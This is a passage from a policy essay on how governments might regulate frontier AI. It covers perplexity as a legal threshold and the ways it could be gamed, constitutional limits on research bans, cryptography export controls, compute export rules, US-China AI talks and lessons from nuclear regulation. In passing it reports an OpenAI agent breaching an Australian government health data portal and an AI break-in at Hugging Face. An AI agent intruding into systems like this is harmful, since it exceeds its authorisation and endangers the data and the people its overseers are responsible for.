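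Pachocki gives four caveats himself, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes:

- Laboratories use different test passages and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Predicting tokens isn't a task that anyone cares about in itself.
- The score misses improvements made after the first stage of training, above all step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable.

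Models are hard to compare partly because developers' software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the next word in a passage a 25% chance. One developer's software treats the word as a single token, which gives a log-perplexity of 1.39. The other's splits it into two tokens with a 50% chance each, which gives 0.69. The models predict equally well, yet only the second would appear to be in the dangerous range. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's software uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. A company could also bring a model back within the law by using longer tokens.

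Regulators could fix this by measuring the error per byte of text instead of per token. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this when he published a score of 0.819 for one of his company's models. Microsoft didn't need the fix, because it already used OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI had given it access to the test passage. Even with a common unit, a developer could leave most computer code out of the first stage of training to get a worse score on this passage, then add the code later.

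Perplexity leaves out reasoning, which is a more serious problem for a legal limit. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A ban on any model with a better score than GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of the company's progress in between. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, which would help but would also bring back the problems of ability tests.

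Choosing a limit is hard because the lowest possible score is unknown. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest score to bring larger increases in ability, so a limit set slightly too low might permit a very large increase. He proposed no initial limit or starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

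Perplexity also can't show how intelligent a model is relative to people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predict the next token worse than even small language models, which were plainly not superintelligent. OpenAI would need some other measure for its first principle. For the first threshold, it proposes to focus on whether people can monitor a model's behaviour, which engineers can at least study now. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the present method of reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Someone independent would still have to decide whether a new method was good enough, and outsiders can't yet check even the published scores.

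### Free speech and secret research

The US Constitution treats a rule about machines very differently from a rule about ideas. Running 10,000 chips for a month is conduct, and governments routinely license dangerous conduct. Even when conduct expresses something, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) lets the government restrict it for an important reason unrelated to the message, if the rule doesn't restrict more speech than it needs to. A limit on training computation applies regardless of what the model will output, so it would have a good chance of being upheld in court.

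Courts are less certain to uphold a licensing requirement for releasing a finished model. Developers could argue that a model's parameters are speech, or that the government is deciding what the public may read. Federal appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Parameters are harder for people to read than code and do even more when a computer runs them, which probably helps the government. If courts treated release as speech, a licensing agency would need narrow standards, short deadlines and quick review by a judge, as the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

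A ban on publishing an algorithm would be much harder to defend in court. It would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. A court might allow an exception for a paper that would lead directly to a catastrophe. But dangerous AI is likely to depend on many papers, each fairly harmless alone, and the government would struggle to prove that any one of them would do enough harm to justify a ban. A treaty wouldn't make the ban constitutional, since the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties can't override constitutional rights.

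Classification doesn't easily solve the problem. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls or pays for. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research with no clear connection to national security. Congress created an exception by statute for atomic weapons data. It has also allowed secrecy orders on private patent applications, but AI companies can keep an algorithm secret instead of applying for a patent.

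The government has much more power over people who work for it, because it can make employees and contractors promise secrecy. The Supreme Court enforced such a promise against a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). This gives a public monopoly on frontier research a legal advantage over a ban on private research, because a ban would have to silence people who never promised secrecy.

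### Controls on cryptography

The United States has already tried to control mathematical ideas that anyone could use on an ordinary computer. Until the 1970s, governments did most serious research on cryptography, the science of secret codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The next year three researchers at MIT found a practical version, now called RSA.

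In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned the engineers' professional society that publishing cryptography research might break the laws on arms exports. He wrote as a private citizen, but researchers took the warning seriously. Stanford's lawyers worried about the risk to Hellman's students, so Hellman presented their papers himself at a conference that October. But in 1978 the Justice Department privately advised the White House that using the export rules against scientists' publications would be unconstitutional.

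The NSA then tried persuasion, and from the early 1980s it invited researchers to submit papers for voluntary review before publication. Some did, but those who refused could still publish. The government shifted its stricter controls to software, classing programs with strong encryption as munitions.

US companies could easily export encryption programs with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French student found one by trying keys for eight days on borrowed computers. The government raised the usual limit to 56 bits, which allows 65,536 times as many keys, but in 1998 campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. As computers got faster, encryption within the same limit became easier to break, much as AI trained within the same compute threshold becomes more capable when algorithms improve.

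Export rules that separated ideas from products also treated the same code differently in print and in digital form. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the code printed in it. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT's press published the program's code as a book, which people overseas could legally buy and scan.

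Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that his code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999) an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one, because officials had nearly unlimited discretion and applicants had no right to a timely decision or court review.

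*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court could decide it again. The court had also objected mainly to how the licences worked. A system with clear standards and quick appeals might have been upheld, although it would still have had to deal with code already on computers around the world.

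The controls left foreign customers with weaker products for years, and companies often sold the same weak version at home to avoid making two. But the controls didn't keep the ideas secret. Even complete secrecy gave governments only a short lead. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found essentially the same methods as the Stanford and MIT teams by 1974 and told nobody outside government, but those teams rediscovered them within about three years.

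Frontier AI may be easier to contain than cryptography was. The most valuable methods belong to a few companies that already hide them from competitors, and using them at full scale still takes thousands of chips, whereas anyone with a personal computer could run PGP. A ban that began under these conditions would require keeping far fewer secrets than the NSA had to keep. That advantage would disappear if a company published its methods, or if outsiders found them independently and needed only a few dozen chips to use them.

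## Whether rules that stop at a border are enough

Even a well-drafted law binds only the people its government can reach. A local law can be enough to address a harm that a place can prevent by itself, such as biased hiring in New York City, but not one that also depends on what its neighbours do.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this dependence in 1983 with an imaginary island. Each citizen owns a slice of the coast and decides how high to build the sea wall on it. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so a high wall is wasted if a neighbour's is low. Scott Barrett, who studies treaties, applied the idea to international problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. With climate change, every contribution helps, because cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide in Denmark does as much good as cutting a tonne in India. Eradicating smallpox, by contrast, depended on the weakest participant.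 Every other country had to stay on guard until health workers had stopped the disease in Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977.

If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n countries, the protection G that they all receive is:

- G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ when every contribution helps
- G = the smallest of x₁, x₂, … xₙ when the weakest participant decides

Dangerous AI research falls between the two. If an accident in any country could harm all the others, each country that becomes safer reduces the total risk, but the total can't fall below the risk from the most careless country.

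### An example with invented numbers

Suppose ten jurisdictions do frontier research, and each has a 1% chance every year of causing a catastrophe that harms all ten. If the chances are independent, the total is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

Nine of the ten then pass rules that cut their own chance to 0.1%. The table shows what happens if the tenth does nothing, and what happens if research moves there and raises its chance to 5%. All the figures are made up to show the arithmetic.

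| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules anywhere** | 9.6% | 63% |
| **Nine regulate, and the tenth stays at 1%** | 1.9% | 17% |
| **Nine regulate, and the tenth rises to 5%** | 5.9% | 45% |
| **Nine cut their risk to zero, and the tenth rises to 5%** | 5.0% | 40% |
| **All ten cut their risk to 0.1%** | 1.0% | 10% |

Rules in nine jurisdictions remove about four-fifths of the yearly risk, even if the tenth ignores them. About half of that gain is lost when research moves to the tenth. The rules would make the world less safe overall only if the tenth jurisdiction's risk rose to nearly 9%. Once the research has moved, the nine gain very little from stricter rules at home. They would do better to persuade the tenth to adopt even a modest rule. If that rule cut the tenth's yearly risk from 5% to 2%, the total risk across all ten would fall to 2.9%.

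Most frontier research happens in the United States, with China second, rather than being spread evenly over ten places as in the example. An American law would therefore cover a large share of the danger, while a Norwegian law would cover almost none. The example also assumes that a careless jurisdiction would probably get through any given year without disaster. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the tenth jurisdiction's risk approaches 100% once it can build superintelligence, and the rules in the other nine only delay the disaster.

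### How easily could research move?

People can move most easily. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour point to researchers who have left American companies for new ones in France and Israel or for jobs in China. A finished model can move even faster because it is only a file.

Data centres are much harder to move. A large one uses as much electricity as a city, and its owner has to find the power, land and cooling before installing the chips. Cryptocurrency miners left China within months of its 2021 ban, but a frontier laboratory would leave behind far more expensive equipment. But other countries are building data centres that such a laboratory could move to. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* mentions a campus planned for Abu Dhabi that would draw one gigawatt, about the output of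 a large nuclear reactor.

Until November 2026, American export controls covered shipments of chips, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that some of these companies rushed to reserve capacity abroad ahead of a new American rule. This is good evidence that developers will send their work across a border when the law blocks them at home, if they can rent chips there.

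Investors and customers tie companies to a country more firmly. An American developer that moved to Abu Dhabi to avoid a training limit would still want to sell to American businesses, and Congress could forbid the sale of models trained beyond the limit. Congress could also apply the limit to American companies wherever they train, just as the law against bribing foreign officials already covers them abroad. To escape such a law, a company would have to give up its American ownership and perhaps many of its American staff.

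### How export controls extend American law

The United States can regulate chips outside its territory because most advanced chips depend on American designs, software or manufacturing equipment. It claims authority over chips made with that technology even when a Taiwanese factory produces them and a Malaysian company buys them.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended this authority from owning chips to renting them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule can also apply to chips already in place. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example,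 needs American permission to start renting them to a Chinese company above the limit.

The limit equals the full computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their peak speed, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's treaty would allow, in about 15 days. They would need about five months for 10²⁵ and more than 40 years for 10²⁷, roughly the scale of today's frontier models. The rule would therefore make it very hard to rent enough chips to train a frontier model, but not a smaller one. A company might also get around the rule by renting just under the limit from each of several unlinked data centres, although training across scattered sites is slower.

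Commerce also required licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for companies with American headquarters, if exporters report the transactions. An American developer could therefore still build a data centre in Malaysia. Washington designed the controls to hold back China, and they don't limit how the leading American companies train their models. If Congress adopted such a limit, it would need to end that exclusion or write the limit to cover American companies abroad.

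The new rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department's export bureau had advised that selling computing power was a service outside its rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had this authority.

Export controls stop working if the target country learns to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was buying few of the H200s that Washington will license because it wanted to develop domestic alternatives, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He guessed that China was "probably many years behind". The controls give China more reason to catch up. They can also make allies look for other suppliers, especially after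 Washington alarmed AI policy experts abroad by cutting off access to Anthropic's Fable model, as Manthorpe describes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*.

### The Brussels effect

A government without a chip industry can still influence foreign companies that want to sell to its people. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, called this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the European Union's habit of setting standards that companies follow worldwide. When the EU required phones to use a common charging port, for example, Apple changed the iPhone everywhere instead of making a separate European model.

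A local rule can protect people outside its borders when the market is too valuable for companies to leave and making one version of a product costs less than making two. AI models partly meet these conditions. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so if the EU requires a safety test during training, customers everywhere may benefit. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the developer trained it in California.

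But a company can also sell its product in some places and not others. Meta withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. A model that a developer keeps for its own staff, perhaps to help build the next model, never enters the European market. The Brussels effect is therefore stronger for products than for the internal research that most worries supporters of a ban.

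The EU could try to close this gap by refusing to admit models from any company that didn't follow EU rules in all its laboratories. Drug regulators do something similar when they inspect a foreign factory before letting its medicines in. AI companies might accept such inspections to keep their European customers. But if they thought secret research was worth more than those customers, they could leave, and Europe would lose both their products and its influence over their research.

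Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that when countries' rules differ, governments and companies face a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, where companies shift work to the country with the weakest rules, and regulatory fragmentation, where they must comply with many conflicting systems. He expects this trade-off to push countries with similar interests into clubs with common rules. A club that included the United States and the makers of advanced chips could cover nearly all frontier research outside China, but one without the United States would cover much less.

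### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

American officials often object that strict rules at home would help China overtake the United States. Bessent argues in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) that the best protection against foreign AI is for American laboratories to keep their "substantial lead", and calls the laboratories "our shield". Countries well behind the frontier make a similar argument. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports that a British minister answered a call for an international moratorium by saying that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in AI.

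The size of the American lead is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had put the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about three months. In November 2026, Amodei estimated that the American lead over China was rarely more than six to 12 months. These comparisons depend largely on models that companies have released or described. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability, so the real lead may at times be longer.

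A lead of a few months doesn't mean that any regulation would soon use it up. If a rule slows American developers by a fraction s while Chinese developers keep their pace, a lead of L months lasts for:

T = L ÷ s

A seven-month lead would last only seven months if American developers stopped completely. If a rule made them 10% slower, the lead would last 70 months, or nearly six years. This calculation probably overstates how quickly the lead would shrink, because Chinese developers learn partly from American ones. Leahy and Alfour say Chinese companies have used public access to American models to train their own. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, though they might still make progress on their own.

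In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, criticizes a broader belief he calls "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three mistaken assumptions: that a technological lead will last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that faster innovation makes a country safer.

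He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models, from 9% to 2% in 13 months, as evidence of how long a lead lasts. The figures come from a chatbot ranking in which users choose the answer they prefer, so they show little about whether China was equally close in hacking or weapon design. They also date from early 2025, but his general point fits the more recent estimates. If a rival can copy an advance within a year, a government that gives up safety for speed may still face the danger long after it has lost the advantage.

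Supporters of the race can answer that even six months could matter if a laboratory used the time to find and repair weaknesses in banks, power grids and government systems. This is probably the best case for Bessent's shield. But a lead wouldn't protect the United States from accidents at its own laboratories, which can also harm other countries. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports Australia's finding that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

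Abiri responds to concerns about innovation by arguing that clear rules can help companies by making liability predictable and attracting investment. He also cites research on environmental standards, which generally found only small effects on competitiveness. That research is useful evidence about disclosure, testing and security rules, but it doesn't apply well to a ban on training, because developers can't comply by improving their models the way carmakers can meet emissions standards by improving their engines.

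Abiri argues that deregulation would expose a country first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Each government would also be encouraging the others to take the same risks. This argument supports common safety rules, and some national rules even before other countries agree to them. It doesn't show that a country should stop frontier research on its own, and Abiri's stated aim is stronger regulation.

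### Why ControlAI opposes a national ban on data centres

Senator Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, several months before he proposed to ban superintelligence. Towns restrict data centres mostly to protect their residents, but a national moratorium would be an attempt to slow AI itself by restricting the equipment it needs.

ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, but Leahy and Alfour oppose this way of doing it. They argue that companies blocked from building in the United States could:

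- build in the United Arab Emirates or elsewhere;
- train on the data centres they already have;
- spend the money on better algorithms.

They cite the researcher Andrej Karpathy to show what better algorithms can do. He estimated that training OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 may have cost $43,000 and that training an equivalent now costs about $73. That is a nearly 600-fold drop, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some of the drop came from better chips, so it overstates how much algorithms contributed. But a ban on new buildings wouldn't stop companies from putting better chips in existing ones either.

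These arguments show that a data-centre ban wouldn't stop progress, but it could still slow it. Leahy and Alfour themselves say better algorithms are only about as important as greater scale, so a developer that could no longer add data centres would lose one of its two main routes to a more capable model, at least until it built elsewhere. A delay of a year or two might be worth having for someone who wants time for safety research.

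They also object that the United States would give up military, scientific and economic benefits while China kept them. They separate superintelligence from its "precursors", such as computing power and today's models, which have many legitimate uses. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if it acts alone, since a system nobody can control would threaten the government that allowed it, but should restrict the precursors only when others do. The distinction makes sense in principle, but it depends on a workable legal definition of superintelligence. If the law set the threshold too high, a national ban would permit almost all the work that leads to superintelligence.

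Their alternative is an agreement that takes effect only when enough countries have joined, so that nobody has to stop first. The Paris climate agreement worked this way, coming into force in 2016 after at least 55 countries responsible for at least 55% of emissions had accepted it. A similar clause for AI could name the United States and China, or require members to control a certain share of the world's advanced chips. This removes the fear of stopping alone, but it gives each essential country a veto, and the agreement restrains nobody until they all join.

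### What the United States and China have agreed

States can also agree on common standards without banning anything. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

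Bessent wanted the November talks to cover sharing testing methods as well as alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has published enough detail to show how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after a warning.

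Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. But he said each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, and even California's SB 53 might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. A government can't warn another about an accident that a company has kept secret, so the international channel depends on better national rules.

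Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard for either side to accept limits. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The understanding concerns how governments use AI in war, so it doesn't limit private research. Bessent also said it wouldn't affect the two countries'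 competition for the lead.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and most other large economies. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) confirmed that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the group in 2027. He proposes four guardrails:

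1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal would leave frontier research legal. If countries turned the second and third guardrails into law, a company would find it harder to escape reporting and inspection by moving. In the invented example, this could bring the tenth jurisdiction closer to the other nine. But "can check" might mean anything from reading a company's own report to working inside its laboratory, and the announcement includes no penalty for a country or company that refuses.

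Earlier agreements suggest that governments will sign general principles more readily than duties. The United States, China and 26 other countries joined the EU in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety 'Bletchley Declaration'* (2023). It didn't oblige them to. The Council of Europe's AI convention would bind the countries that ratify it, but it largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. Britain signed it in 2024, but nearly two years later a member of the House of Lords was still asking when the government would ratify it, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports.

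The G20 has already taken a position closer to Washington's. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), published in September, focuses on productivity, growth and workers' skills. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that the group supported relying on existing agencies before creating new ones for AI. This doesn't rule out common safety standards, since existing agencies could enforce them. Trump's opposition to international guardrails is a larger obstacle, because the G20 normally acts by consensus. The United States also has limited capacity to carry out such standards. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's.

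The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Countries could write those standards into their own laws without waiting for the whole G20 to agree.

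## What nuclear regulation shows

Governments have already tried to control nuclear technology in most of the ways people now propose for AI. They have forbidden private companies to make dangerous nuclear material, considered giving it to an international body, licensed companies to use it, and promised each other that they would police those companies. These approaches differed in whom they restricted and what they left legal.

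| Rule | Whom it bound | What private parties could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **US Atomic Energy Act (1946)** | Everyone under American jurisdiction | Research, with small amounts of material lent by the government |
| **Baruch Plan (proposed 1946)** | All countries and their citizens | Research on anything except explosives, under licence |
| **US Atomic Energy Act (1954)** | Everyone under American jurisdiction | Build and run reactors, under licence |
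| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970)** | Governments that joined | Civilian work that their own government allowed |
| **California's reactor moratorium (1976)** | Companies wanting to build in California | Run existing plants, or build in other states |
| **UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)** | Every UN member, which must then bind people on its territory | Civilian work, under national controls |

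### The American monopoly

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, usually plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Plutonium comes from reactors. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a bomb-maker has to enrich it by removing most of the rest. The amount of natural uranium required is:

F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w)

Here P is the weight of enriched uranium, and p, f and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the enriched uranium, the natural uranium and the waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing that much at 90% enrichment, with waste that is 0.3% uranium-235, takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and an industrial plant to process it.

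The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* concentrated on fissile material. It made the government the owner of all such material in the country and compensated anyone who had held some. Nobody else could produce it or own a plant for producing it, except for research equipment too slow to make enough for a bomb in "a reasonable period of time". The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft AI treaty is based on the same idea.

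The Act did not ban private research or require a licence for it. It directed the new Atomic Energy Commission to lend out enough material for "widespread independent research", in amounts too small for a bomb. Congress even specified that the ban on making atomic weapons did not prohibit research on them.

The Act's secrecy rules removed much of this freedom. Information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power was "restricted data" unless the Commission cleared it for publication. A person who passed on such data intending to harm the United States could face execution. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. Companies could study reactors but could not sell them or freely publish what they learned.

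The ban on private production succeeded partly because there was almost none to stop. The Army had paid for the bomb plants, and companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide had run them under contract. After 1946, contractors kept running them for the Atomic Energy Commission.

Removing private owners did not slow the work down. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the early attempts at control, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). In 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The government built it anyway because it feared the Soviet Union, and a ban on private production did nothing to reduce that fear.

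### How long the secrets lasted

Physicists began keeping results secret before the government asked them to. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others held back several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites this episode while considering whether the government could classify AI research. Withholding the graphite result may have delayed the German program by years, though this depended on the German scientists' mistake.

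The larger secret lasted about four years. Two senior government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in that time, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in August 1949. The 1946 Act also stopped the United States from sharing information about industrial uses with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the first bomb. Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

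By the 1960s, people who had never seen a secret document could work out a bomb's basic design. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had produced a design that experts thought credible. The main thing they still lacked to build a weapon was plutonium.

Courts have barely tested whether the government can use the Act to silence private citizens. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had never had access to classified documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much the same information. Mark and Scher think the Act offers a precedent for classifying AI research, but they expect courts to require proof of a "direct, immediate, and irreparable"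 threat, a standard the 1979 judge found the article met.

### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was writing the 1946 Act, American officials were also working on a plan to put the world's dangerous nuclear activity under one international body. Oppenheimer was the main technical adviser. The plan became the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two men who oversaw it.

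In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), Oppenheimer and his colleagues rejected a treaty that would ban bombs and rely on inspectors. Power reactors also produce plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what the owners meant to do with it. The report instead proposed taking the legal right to mine uranium or run such reactors away from "individual nations or their citizens" and giving it to an international authority. Any uranium mine or plutonium reactor run by somebody else would then be a "red light" in itself, and nobody would have to prove what it was for.

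This is a strong argument for a public monopoly, and it also applies to AI. If only one laboratory in the world could legally train models above a threshold, inspectors who found another doing so would not need to establish its purpose. But they would first have to find it, and that would be harder than finding a uranium mine.

The authority would do research as well as police everyone else. Oppenheimer's group argued that otherwise its inspectors would soon know too little to recognise a new danger, and good scientists would not want to work for it. They noted that the enormous size of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge was not "a law of nature". They were right, since later centrifuges did the same job in much smaller buildings with far less electricity.

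The proposed international nuclear authority would not have controlled everything, because its planners thought a total monopoly might be impossible to negotiate. Research that could not lead to a bomb would have stayed open to countries and private parties.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. The main terms were:

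1. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest.
2. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and their citizens could do other atomic research under licence.
3. Violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its veto at the UN to escape it.
4. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

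The Soviet Union would not accept this order of events because it would have had to open its territory to a uranium survey while the Americans still had their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked out after the first stages having given up very little. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, which would have required the United States to take the first risk. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would stay.

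The UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none in December 1946 for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, calls the negotiations "a debate in name only", and the Soviet bomb project continued throughout. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that both governments were soon negotiating mostly for propaganda. Oppenheimer complained that American leaders had never raised the matter with the Soviet leadership at the highest level, according to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026).

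People who want an AI treaty interpret the failure differently. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes it to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and suggests designing treaties that make doing so easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post on the lessons for superintelligence, suggests that a monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Later events support this, but one attempt at the start of the Cold War can't show that a monopoly would always fail.

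MIRI's draft keeps a veto for the United States and China, which makes it easier for both to sign. Baruch opposed a veto because he thought the bomb left too little time for argument. He warned that a country which seized one of the authority's plants could have a weapon within 12 months.

### From monopoly to licences

In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had announced a programme called Atoms for Peace the previous December, offering other countries nuclear knowledge for civilian use, and American companies wanted to sell reactors. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership but preserved the Commission's power to regulate the material, according to legal notes published by CustomsMobile.

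Companies were unwilling to build reactors even with a licence, because one bad accident could have bankrupted them. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million and promised that the government would cover $500 million of it. Companies kept the profits from their reactors even though the public had taken on much of the risk.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics said it usually put promotion first. Congress abolished it in 1974 and divided its work between separate regulatory and research bodies, as EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* describes. A government that ran a frontier AI project and also licensed its private competitors would have much the same conflict of interest.

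### States accept inspection and control their own companies

By the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than experts had expected, so an international authority could no longer realistically own every mine. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear activity but leaves ownership to others.

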